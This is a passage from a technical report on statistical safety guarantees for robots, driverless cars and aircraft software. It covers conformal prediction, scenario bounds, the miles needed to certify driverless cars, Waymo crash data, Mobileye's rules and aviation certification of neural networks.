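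The grid needs many samples when the state has many variables. The table shows how many it takes to put every state within 0.1 of a sample, if each variable runs from 0 to 1.

| What the state describes | Variables | Samples in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the robot | 2 | 64 |
| Position and velocity of the robot | 4 | 10,000 |
| The same, plus one person | 8 | 2.6 billion |
| The same, plus two people | 12 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

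At one sample per second, collecting the grid for one person would take about 81 years. A larger L requires more samples. If L were 2, every state would have to lie within 0.05 of a sample, which would take roughly 200 times as many samples for eight variables. Samari and colleagues consider both this approach and the scenario method suitable mainly for simulators, where engineers can start as many runs as they like from any state.

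The number of variables does not appear in the scenario bound, and Wu and colleagues conclude that their methods should scale well to large systems. But a barrier for a larger system usually has more coefficients, which require more samples. The simplest polynomials in their experiments have 2ⁿ coefficients for n state variables. For these, the number of samples rises from 15,053 for two variables to 114,253 for seven, which is still far slower growth than with the grid.

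L is the harder requirement to meet, because engineers who do not know how the robot moves can hardly know how fast its behaviour changes from one state to the next. The steepest change in the data is not a safe substitute for L, because it can be smaller than the true maximum but never larger. If a wheel grips on one side of the edge of a wet patch and slides on the other, there may be no finite L.

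Knowing more about the robot can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If the robot is linear, so that its next state is a weighted sum of its present state and the motor commands, a single recorded run can be enough. Samari and colleagues require the run to have at least as many steps as there are state variables and commands combined. For four variables and two motors, that is six steps, compared with 10,000 grid samples. The commands must vary enough to reveal every weight, and any measurement noise must have a known limit. The guarantee is deterministic, but few robots are linear over their whole range.

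### Safety margins from past prediction errors

So far the robot's surroundings were as predictable as its motors. People are not, and a common approach is to train a network to predict where each person will be in, say, one second. The robot then keeps out of a circle around each predicted position. Conformal prediction is a way to choose the radius of the circle from the network's past errors. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe a version with four steps:

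1. Train the network, then set it aside and collect n new situations for calibration.
2. In each situation, measure the distance between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Use the error in place (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the radius.

With 1,000 errors and a target of 90%, the radius is the 901st smallest error. If the next error and the first 1,000 are independent and come from the same distribution, the next is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so it is no larger than the 901st with probability 901/1,001, just over 90%. This argument works for any network and any distribution of errors. But a target of 99.9% requires at least 999 errors, and with fewer the only valid radius is infinite.

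When several people are nearby, engineers can use the largest error in each situation, so that one radius covers everyone at once. Lindemann and colleagues do this for a simulated robot that must come within 0.6 of two target areas whose positions it can measure only with noisy sensors. They calculate a radius C that covers both sensor errors with 95% probability, then plan a path that comes within 0.6 − C of each measured position. That path comes within 0.6 of the true positions whenever both errors are within C.

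This guarantee has a single layer of probability, because its 90% is an average over both the calibration sets the engineers might have collected and the next situation. It therefore does not bound the failure rate for the radius they install. Once they have collected one set, the radius is fixed, and it may cover more or less than 90% of future errors. If the errors vary continuously, the share covered follows a known distribution, which is Beta(901, 100) for 1,000 calibration errors and a target of 90%. Its mean is 90.0% and its standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points. Coverage is between about 88.1% and 91.8% in 95% of calibration sets, and below 90% in about 48% of them.

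To obtain a chance constraint, engineers use a slightly larger error as the radius. If they want 95% confidence that the circle covers at least 90% of future errors, they can use the Beta distribution to find which error in the ranking to choose. Lindemann and colleagues also give two simpler but more conservative formulas.

| Guarantee and method | Error used as the radius |
|---|---|
| 90% coverage on average | 901st of 1,000 |
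| 90% coverage with 95% confidence, from the Beta distribution | 916th |
| The same, from a formula suited to small ε | 932nd |
| The same, from Hoeffding's inequality | 940th |

When the radius is the 916th smallest of the 1,000 calibration errors, 84 errors are larger. An ordinary test that allows 84 failures in 1,000 trials supports the same claim, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Lin and Bansal prove more generally that this form of conformal prediction reduces to a scenario method. Engineers usually use the scenario method to design a controller and conformal prediction to measure the errors of a finished component.

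### When people stop behaving as they did

The ranking argument fails if the next error comes from a different distribution than the calibration errors. In the station hall, the robot itself may cause this. If engineers recorded the calibration data while the robot was parked in a corner, the people they recorded walked straight ahead. Once the robot moves through the crowd, people stop, step aside or turn around, and the network's errors grow.

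Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited change between the calibration data and operation. Engineers state how far apart the two distributions can be, and the method chooses a higher place in the ranking of calibration errors to match. One measure of this distance is the largest difference in the probability of any event. If no event is more than 5 percentage points more likely in operation than in the calibration data, a radius that covers 95% of the calibration errors still covers 90% in operation, so with 1,000 errors the engineers use the 951st smallest. If the difference can reach 10 points, they would need to cover all possible errors, so the radius becomes infinite and the robot can no longer move. The permitted distance is also an assumption that the calibration data alone cannot confirm.

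Lindemann and colleagues describe two less demanding forms of protection. If only the mix of situations changes, such as when more children are in the hall, engineers can give more weight to the calibration errors for children. They need to know how much more common each situation has become, and the errors within each kind of situation must stay the same.

Adaptive conformal prediction requires no assumptions about the distribution and corrects the target during operation. With a step size of 0.01 and a permitted error rate of 10%, the working value of ε rises by 0.001 whenever the person stays inside the circle and falls by 0.009 whenever the person leaves it. Nine successes cancel one miss, which steers the long-run miss rate towards 10%. The guarantee applies only to that long-run average, so misses can still cluster early in operation, and for a robot among people those misses could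 be accidents.

### A third layer for random disturbances

If a person may step left or right from the same position, a single recorded step no longer shows whether a state is safe. Wu and colleagues address systems like this, in which both the motion and the distribution of the disturbances are unknown. Their guarantee has three layers:

P( for at least 1 − α₁ of states, P(next state is safe) ≥ 1 − α₂ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

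The innermost probability is over the disturbances, 1 − α₁ is a share of the states, and the outer probability is over the data sets that the engineers might have collected. So for most data sets, most states are safe under most disturbances. The claim applies only if the method finds a valid barrier for the samples.

With α₁ = α₂ = 0.05, the engineers first bound the probability that a random state and a random disturbance together violate the condition. They need that probability to be at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If more than 5% of states failed more than 5% of the time, the combined probability would exceed 0.0025, so the bound implies that at most 5% of states fail that often. The extra layer makes the data requirement about 20 times larger. At δ = 10⁻⁶, a barrier with four coefficients takes 15,053 samples, whereas a single layer with ε = 0.05 would take 753.

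Engineers who can restart the robot from the same state can instead use 3,764 states and record 45 steps from each. This requires a quarter as many states but 11 times as many steps in total, so it makes sense where a simulator can easily repeat a state.

The guarantee also covers only one step. Even if the robot visited only good states, a 0.95 probability of safety at each step would give a lower bound of only 0.49 on the probability of staying safe for 14 steps, or 1.4 seconds at ten steps per second. Wu and colleagues propose reapplying the guarantee at each step and acknowledge that it does not make every journey safe. They consider longer guarantees generally infeasible for such systems without further knowledge, such as a Lipschitz constant.

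Their two tests in a driving simulator show how much the guarantee depends on the task. In one, a car has to keep its speed between 20 and 60 km/h. For at least 95% of speeds, the method certified a probability of about 0.98 that the car would stay in that range at the next step. In the other, a car has to stay 5 to 15 metres behind another whose speed varies at random. Two of the three methods found no valid barrier at any useful level. The third did, but its bound on the probability of leaving the safe range in a single step averaged 16%.

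### Confidence spent more than once

When a guarantee combines several estimates, their confidence parameters add up, as the taxiing example showed, and this is easy to overlook. Wu and colleagues argue that a 2025 preprint by Nazeri, Badings and colleagues on control from data uses one confidence parameter at several stages of inference without dividing it among them. They say the published guarantee needs further justification because the probability that some stage is wrong could exceed the stated limit.

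Dividing the confidence parameter among many estimates widens their intervals only moderately. With 1,000 intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, moving from 99% confidence in each to 99% confidence in the whole set makes them about 1.5 times as wide, which weakens every figure that depends on them.

Samples can be overused in the same way. Wu and colleagues correct a theorem in a 2020 paper that two of them co-wrote, *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems*. The original proof applied the scenario method twice, once for the starting states and once for the moments in time, and used the same sampled moments both times. The second application assumes fresh samples, but the first had already fitted its solution to those moments. The new proof uses disturbances that are independent of the data used to construct the barrier.

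They raise a similar doubt about three other papers, which take a bound for one fixed function and apply it to a function that the engineers picked after seeing the data. A bound can hold with high probability for each candidate separately and still fail for the one that happened to fit best. These objections show that the stated confidence may be too high, but not that the controllers are unsafe. Overstated confidence is hard to detect by experiment when δ is supposed to be one in a million.

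### How far the bounds lie from measured behaviour

Even a correct bound may greatly understate how safe the system is. Wu and colleagues measured this gap on a model of two interacting species, where the safe region is a circle and the disturbance is random. For several states, they compared the certified probability of staying in the region at the next step with the share of a million simulated next steps that stayed in it. They also calculated a bound with a standard method that uses the full model instead of samples.

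| State | Certified from samples | Certified from the full model | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.80, −0.50) | 0.299 | 0.000 | 0.445 |
| (−0.80, 0.59) | 0.544 | 0.023 | 0.690 |
| (0.07, −0.90) | 0.711 | 0.434 | 0.834 |
| (0.10, 0.84) | 0.756 | 0.662 | 0.898 |
| (−0.03, 0.15) | 0.967 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Near the edge of the region, the bound from samples is about 0.12 to 0.15 too low. The bound from the full model has no δ, but it is much worse there. Wu and colleagues suspect that the reason is the form of the barrier. Their method uses separate formulas inside and outside the region, while the standard method looks for one polynomial that meets every condition everywhere, and that polynomial may be too simple to take advantage of an exact model.

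In another example, the system never left the safe region in a billion simulated steps, but the certificate still allowed 5% of states to fail 5% of the time. The method could not have supported a much stronger claim with 15,053 samples, however safe the system was.

The number of samples also explains much of the gap in an experiment on a controller for a system with hidden states. Lefringhausen, Srithasan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States*, used 2,000 past commands and noisy measurements from a simulated system. They drew 200 scenarios, each a version of the system and its future noise that fits those data, and looked for commands that kept the output above a limit in all 200. The problem is not convex, so the bound with m does not apply, and they searched for a small group of scenarios that would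 have led to the same commands on its own. The smaller this group, the stronger the bound. In one run, seven scenarios were enough, and with 99% confidence the probability of a violation was at most 10.22%.

Over 81 successful runs, the bound averaged 11.02%. When Lefringhausen and colleagues applied the commands to the actual simulated system, the output broke the limit in 4 runs, or 4.94%. The average bound is about twice this observed rate, but four violations in 81 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 1.4% to 12.2%, so the experiment cannot show how far the bound is from the true rate.

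Most of the gap between 5% and 11% seems to come from the small number of scenarios, not the method. If the true violation rate is 5%, an ordinary test of finished commands on 200 new scenarios would find about ten violations, which would support a bound no lower than 9.8% at 99% confidence. A better formula would not remove that part of the gap.

More scenarios would take more computing time, most of which already goes to calculating the guarantee. On average, finding the commands took about six minutes and calculating the bound took more than four hours. In 19 of the 100 runs, the program found no acceptable commands.

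The bound also assumes that engineers know the general form of the system's equations and need to learn only the numbers in them. Lefringhausen and colleagues repeated the experiment without this knowledge, using a general-purpose set of functions and 100 scenarios. The output broke the limit in only 2 of 77 successful runs. No guarantee applies to these runs, because the general-purpose functions cannot represent the system exactly.

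## Driverless cars: how many miles a statistical guarantee needs

The most direct way to certify a driverless car is to treat the whole car as one component and test it on public roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. With ε = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and δ = 0.05, the failure-free formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night, averaging 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

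Passing this test would show that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, but like any test that allows no failures, it rejects many good candidates. A car with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers would pass only 9% of the time. A test that can recognise a moderately better car has to tolerate some deaths and compare two rates, which takes far more driving. If the car's death rate is a fraction A below the human rate H, the formula that Kalra and Paddock use simplifies to

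n = (z²/H) × (1 − A)/A²,

where z depends on how reliable the test has to be. For 95% confidence, z is 1.645, and a car with 20% fewer deaths needs 5 billion miles. Even then, it has only an even chance of passing. Raising that chance to 80% raises z to 2.487 and the distance to 11 billion miles. Because A is squared in the denominator, a car with only 5% fewer deaths would need 215 billion.

Injuries and crashes are much more frequent than deaths, so they take fewer miles.

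| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, for a car that is 20% better (80% chance of passing) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

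According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), such calculations are inaccurate for small numbers of crashes because they rely on the normal distribution. The error is large for cars much better than people. For a car with 80% fewer deaths, the formula gives 177 million miles, which cannot be right, since even a record with no deaths takes 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 578 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed.

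### What the miles driven so far have settled

Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible for test fleets to drive these distances before the cars went on sale. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, has come close to the smallest distance for deaths, 275 million miles, by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total at the end of 2025 was 170.7 million, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At the average pace of those six months, Waymo would have passed 275 million about a week into July.

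The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human rates.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
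| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

For these outcomes, sampling error is no longer the main source of doubt. The intervals understate the uncertainty in the human rates, because many drivers do not report their crashes to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%, which is still large.

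Another possible bias is that a driverless taxi often travels empty, so fewer people are there to be injured in a crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found nobody on board in 31 of 64 Waymo crashes. But an airbag in a Waymo car deploys whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) are independent of Waymo, though they had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. American rules required operators to report even trivial contacts, such as a parking barrier touching the roof, so the researchers read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they found a crash rate 0.32 times the human rate (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with nonfatal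 injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

The evidence is weaker for some kinds of crash. Waymo had 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Injuries from rear-end collisions fell by 48%, while those from collisions between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so covers every operator that files reports. Its results agree with an earlier comparison over 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which crashes at intersections also fell the most.

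Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. RAND's 275 million miles would be enough only if there were no deaths. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

For a rough comparison, human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on ordinary roads in the same cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate counts vehicles in fatal crashes, so it is not the same measure as RAND's. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 involvements on average, and none at all about a third of the time. Waymo's total of zero is therefore weak evidence. It supports an upper limit of 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Over 271 million miles, the human rate would produce about six involvements. If Waymo had zero or one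 over that distance, that would be good evidence that it has a lower rate than human drivers, while two would fall just short. The comparison may still favor Waymo, since the human figure includes faster suburban roads on which Waymo probably drives less.

Waymo also cites a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known dangers, but it can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only a machine would cause, because the sample contains only crashes that people had.

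### New software and new cities

Waymo's crash count covers miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo pools the versions because splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. The resulting figure is an average weighted towards recent versions, which have driven the most miles, and strictly it guarantees nothing about the next version.

Suppose a company replaced its software every month and discarded all earlier evidence. At Waymo's average pace in the first half of 2026, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 63 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo about 11, enough to show a reduction of at least two-thirds. But a month without a death would support only an upper limit of 18 deaths per 100 million miles, 16 times the national human rate. A company that updates its software monthly therefore has to get most of its evidence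 about deaths from earlier versions or from somewhere other than the road.

A new city raises the same difficulty. Waymo (2026) added Atlanta to its analysis in June. By the end of that month, its cars had driven 8.6 million miles there and had about 7 injury crashes, against 56 expected for human drivers. They had no crashes with serious injuries, which Waymo's tables show as a 100% reduction. But human drivers would be expected to have only 1.9 such crashes over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time.

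A small sample can also make driverless cars look more dangerous than they are. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate in Austin 3% above the human rate, but their estimate was based on two crashes, and the true rate could have been anywhere from 88% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. By June 2026, Waymo's injury crash rate in Austin was 84% below the human rate.

A forecast for a sixth city should probably start from Waymo's own crash rate rather than from its average reduction relative to human drivers. Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in all five areas, while the human rate is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. The percentage reduction therefore ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because the human rates differ. Neither Waymo's rate nor the average reduction covers driving in snow, since none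 of the five areas gets much of it.

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or to other companies. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### How a prior can replace miles

When engineers change one part of the software, they know more about the new version than they could learn from its mileage alone. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without exaggerating it. The assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, then calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them. Bishop and colleagues used this approach for the earlier figures on operating experience.

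Suppose the engineers aim for a death rate g and are confident, with probability θ, that they have achieved it. They need to show that the rate is at most ε, which is higher than g. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly g if they are right and just above ε if they are wrong, because a death-free record then does the least to tell the two apart. After n miles without a death, their confidence that the rate is at most ε is at least

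θe^(−gn) / (θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−εn)).

The table shows how many miles it takes to reach 95% confidence if ε is the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal is a tenth of that rate.

| Prior confidence that the goal has been met | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 95% | None |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

The requirement falls to little more than a quarter of RAND's figure with 90% prior confidence, but is slightly higher than RAND's with 50%. For this to work, g must be below ε. If the engineers were confident only that the rate is at most ε, the least favourable prior would put it either exactly at ε or just above, and no number of miles would distinguish the two cases.

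The prior for an updated version has to include a comparison with the old one. If an assessor is 95% sure that the old version meets the limit, and 90% sure that the new one is at least as safe, the confidence that the new one meets the limit may be as low as 85%. Driving the old version further cannot raise this figure above 90%, because the remaining doubt is about the change. That doubt is hard to reduce for a neural network, since retraining can alter its outputs on inputs unrelated to the intended improvement.

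The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the recorded miles resemble future ones. A prior from simulation or pre-release tests can supply the missing confidence, but then the guarantee is only as good as the argument for that prior. Waymo says it judges each release through a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and uses the crash record to check this process afterwards.

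### Mobileye's split between planning and perception

Another way to reduce test miles is to prove part of the system safe and test only the rest. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed this in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They aimed for one fatal error per billion hours of driving, about a thousandth of the human rate. Mobileye estimated that demonstrating such an improvement on the road would take 30 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety*.

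Planning can cause crashes even when perception is perfect. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic. Although the simulator gave the software the exact location of everything, the software crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.

Mobileye's answer is a set of rules that a program can check. One sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

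d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b₁) − w²/(2b₂).

Here v is the speed of the following car and w that of the car in front. The follower may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b₁ or harder, while the car in front brakes at no more than b₂. If the formula gives a negative result, the minimum distance is zero. If both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, an acceleration of 3 m/s² and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², the distance is about 28 metres. A follower that starts to brake properly as soon as the gap becomes too small cannot hit the car in front, whatever that car does within the assumed limits. Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility.

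The resulting guarantee is deterministic: if every road user obeyed the rules, there would be no collisions. If others break them, it guarantees only that the car will not be to blame. It therefore does not cover most of the crashes Waymo's cars still have. Teoh and colleagues judged the cars to be the main contributor in 5 of 64 crashes and possibly in another 5.

The planner can keep its distance from another car only if the perception system locates that car correctly, so perception needs its own guarantee, and this one is statistical. Mobileye proposes taking a majority vote among several sensing systems, based for instance on cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Suppose each of three systems makes a dangerous error with probability p per hour, and the errors are independent. The probability that at least two are wrong in the same hour is at most 3p², which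 stays within 10⁻⁹ if p is no higher than 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. Showing with 95% confidence that all three systems meet this limit would take about 220,000 hours without an error in any of them, while testing the combined system directly would take 3 billion hours.

Almost all of that saving depends on the systems' errors being independent, and the earlier example of a camera and a radar in heavy rain showed how easily that assumption fails. If just 1% of each system's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once, the joint error rate is at least 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about 180 times the target. The Mobileye researchers allow for some dependence by multiplying p² by a constant c, but someone has to show that c is small. It would take about 900 million hours of driving to confirm from data alone that two systems fail together at most ten times as often as they would if they were independent,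 so most of the original mileage would still be needed. Engineers can instead argue from physics that radar and cameras fail for different reasons. That is a sensible argument for a design, but it is hard to defend when the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, especially if human labellers made the same mistakes in both systems' training data.

The distance rule also depends on numbers that people must choose. If the car in front brakes harder than b₂, for example by hitting an obstacle, the proof no longer applies. Assuming harder braking covers this case but lengthens the distance, and other drivers may then cut in. Rules about what a hidden pedestrian might do involve the same trade-off between caution and being able to drive at all.

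### Making rare crashes frequent in simulation

Simulating trips is cheaper than driving them, but nearly all randomly simulated trips by a good car are still uneventful. Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur in real driving, then corrects the estimate for the difference.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close on one trip in a million. Testers simulate this situation in 10% of 100,000 trips, which is 100,000 times as often as it really happens, so they count each crash as 1/100,000 of a crash. If the driverless car crashes in 200 of the 10,000 dangerous trips, the estimated crash rate is 200 × 10⁻⁵ / 100,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per trip. Ordinary simulation would need 10 billion trips to produce 200 crashes.

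The testers have to know which situations are dangerous. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, describes a method for finding them. After each test, a statistical model updates its estimate of the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and the testers run the next test near it. DNV then draws a share α of the final test cases from the suspected danger zone and the rest from normal operation. The cases from normal operation protect against a mistaken model, because they keep the weight of any single crash from exceeding 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.9, a crash outside the suspected zone has a weight of at most 10. The method gives an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. In tests on a simulated cruise control and a simulated drone, the bounds were tighter than with ordinary sampling.

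Other methods divide the path to a crash into stages. If the gap to the next car becomes dangerously small in 1% of trips, the car fails to brake in time in 1% of those cases, and 1% of these end in contact, the crash rate is one in a million trips. Testers can estimate the probability of each stage from a few thousand runs by restarting the simulation from the stage before. Extreme value theory extrapolates from near misses to crashes that have not occurred. This works only if the distribution of near misses has a particular mathematical form in its far tail, where there are no data to check it.

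These methods reduce only sampling error. If dangerous cut-ins are ten times as common as the testers assumed, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be ten times too low. DNV acknowledges that its bound depends on the simulator being realistic and on the assumed operating conditions.

### A proven bound on residual risk

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, accept that nobody can prove a driverless car safe in every situation. They propose to prove instead that its residual risk, meaning its failure rate in actual use, is below a threshold θ, and then to lower θ step by step. For situations that verification tools can handle, engineers would still prove that no failure occurs. For the rest, He and colleagues show that the failure rate is below θ if

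simulated failure rate + sampling error + error in the model of the car + error in the model of its surroundings < θ.

As a target, this is a probabilistic guarantee. It becomes a chance constraint once engineers estimate the terms from samples, because they can bound the sampling error only with some confidence. In one method that He and colleagues suggest, engineers draw N scenarios and, if none fails, report a bound ε on the probability of failure with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is the failure-free formula again. He and colleagues rate their approach as reliable as a proof for all situations, but that would be true only if the bound on every term were certain.

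The model errors are harder to limit than the sampling error. Suppose θ is one death per 100 million miles and the simulator lacks a kind of situation that always kills someone. The proof fails if that situation occurs more than once per 100 million miles. Ruling this out with 95% confidence takes about 300 million miles of observation, slightly more than RAND's original figure. The one advantage is that ordinary cars with cameras can collect these miles, because the frequency of most situations does not depend on who is driving. But observers have to recognise that the situation is missing from the simulator, and the recordings will not include situations that the driverless car's own behaviour creates. He and colleagues suggest ways to estimate both model errors but say that doing so is difficult.

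### What vehicle rules require as evidence

Regulators have mostly avoided asking for a failure rate with a stated confidence. UN Regulation No. 157, the first international rule for automated driving, requires systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways to be free of unreasonable safety risks. Approval depends on an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and documents, and on track and public-road tests, but the regulation does not set a number of miles. It uses the performance of a competent and careful human driver as the standard for which collisions a system should have avoided.

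A 2022 European Union regulation on fully automated vehicles gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about 750 million miles at 25 miles per hour.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer. This standard is stricter than the comparisons above, which include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. It is also harder to test statistically. Waymo uses an attentive, unimpaired driver as a benchmark in simulations, but says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. An assessor would have to compare behaviour in particular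 situations, or estimate how much lower the human crash rate would be without impaired drivers.

The US federal road safety agency has required operators to report crashes, but not mileage, since 2021. Teoh and colleagues could therefore calculate crash rates only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily. They recommend requiring operators to report miles by month and location, separately for driving with and without a human supervisor.

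## Certifying machine learning in aircraft: how a regulator handles a guarantee that is too weak

Aviation authorities have used numerical failure rates for decades, while road regulators mostly avoid them. Certification rules for large passenger aircraft require every catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent the aircraft from flying and landing safely, to be "extremely improbable". Authorities interpret this as an average probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

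The figure comes from accident records. When regulators derived it, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted to keep system-related accidents below 10⁻⁷ per hour and assumed an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which left 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Small aircraft have a looser limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts 10⁻⁶ per hour for the simplest single-engine aeroplanes.

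The limit applies to failures of the aircraft as a whole, such as losing all pitch control, not to failures of each component. If three flight-control computers each fail independently with probability 10⁻³ per hour, all three fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻⁹. But three computers that run the same neural network on the same image will make the same mistake, so their failures would not be independent. The rules also forbid designs in which a single fault, however rare, can cause a catastrophe.

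### Why software has no failure rate

Engineers begin with a functional hazard analysis (*Formal and Practical Elements*, 2023). They list the functions of the aircraft and its subsystems, how each function could fail, and how severe the result would be. The severity determines a development assurance level, from A for catastrophic failures to E for failures with no effect on safety.

For software, the level determines how much work developers must do under DO-178C, the industry standard that authorities accept. Level A has 71 objectives, which include tracing the code back to written requirements and showing by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Developers who meet these objectives still cannot claim a failure rate for the software. When engineers calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they include failure rates for the hardware but not for the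 software.

Two papers from 1993 explain why nobody measures the failure rate directly. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli showed that testing would take far too long. With ε = 10⁻⁹ per hour and δ = 0.05, the failure-free formula requires 3 × 10⁹ hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a thousand years.

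Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls during debugging, but reaching such low rates would still take impractically long tests. The other is to have several teams write the same program separately and combine the programs' outputs by vote. Experiments had already shown that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Measuring this difference takes about as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the voting system itself.

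Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If all failure rates seem equally likely at first, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so a 50% chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing.

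Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could justify a claim of 10⁻⁹. A careful development process and a good record with similar products both justify more confidence, but no earlier product has run long enough to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ either. A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. They thought all this evidence was worth having but saw no way to establish 10⁻⁹ from it.

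Authorities approve such software anyway, based on its development process. The best defence of this practice is that conventional software can have a favourable prior. Neural networks lack that prior, and much of the evidence that supports it for conventional software does not apply to them. Collins Aerospace (2023), an avionics manufacturer, points out that a few tests can exercise all of a network's code without revealing unintended behaviour or gaps in the training data. Tracing the code to requirements is equally uninformative, because no individual weight represents a design decision.

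### Generalisation bounds as certification evidence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) looked for a replacement with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based flight software. They published their first joint report in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024) describes the second project, which ended in 2021. The two projects extended the usual development process with steps for managing data, controlling the training and testing the trained network. Engineers must also confirm that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they tested.

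Daedalean then applied this process to a landing system in a project with the FAA. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, give the kind of guarantee they were looking for:

P( error in operation − error on the training data < ε ) > 1 − δ.

This is a generalisation bound, so ε limits the gap between the network's error rates in training and in operation, not the failure rate itself. If the network is wrong on 1% of its training images and ε is 0.005, the guarantee allows errors on up to 1.5% of images in operation.

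In the classical theory, the gap depends on the number of training images n and the network's VC dimension d, the measure of flexibility mentioned earlier. A standard form of the bound is

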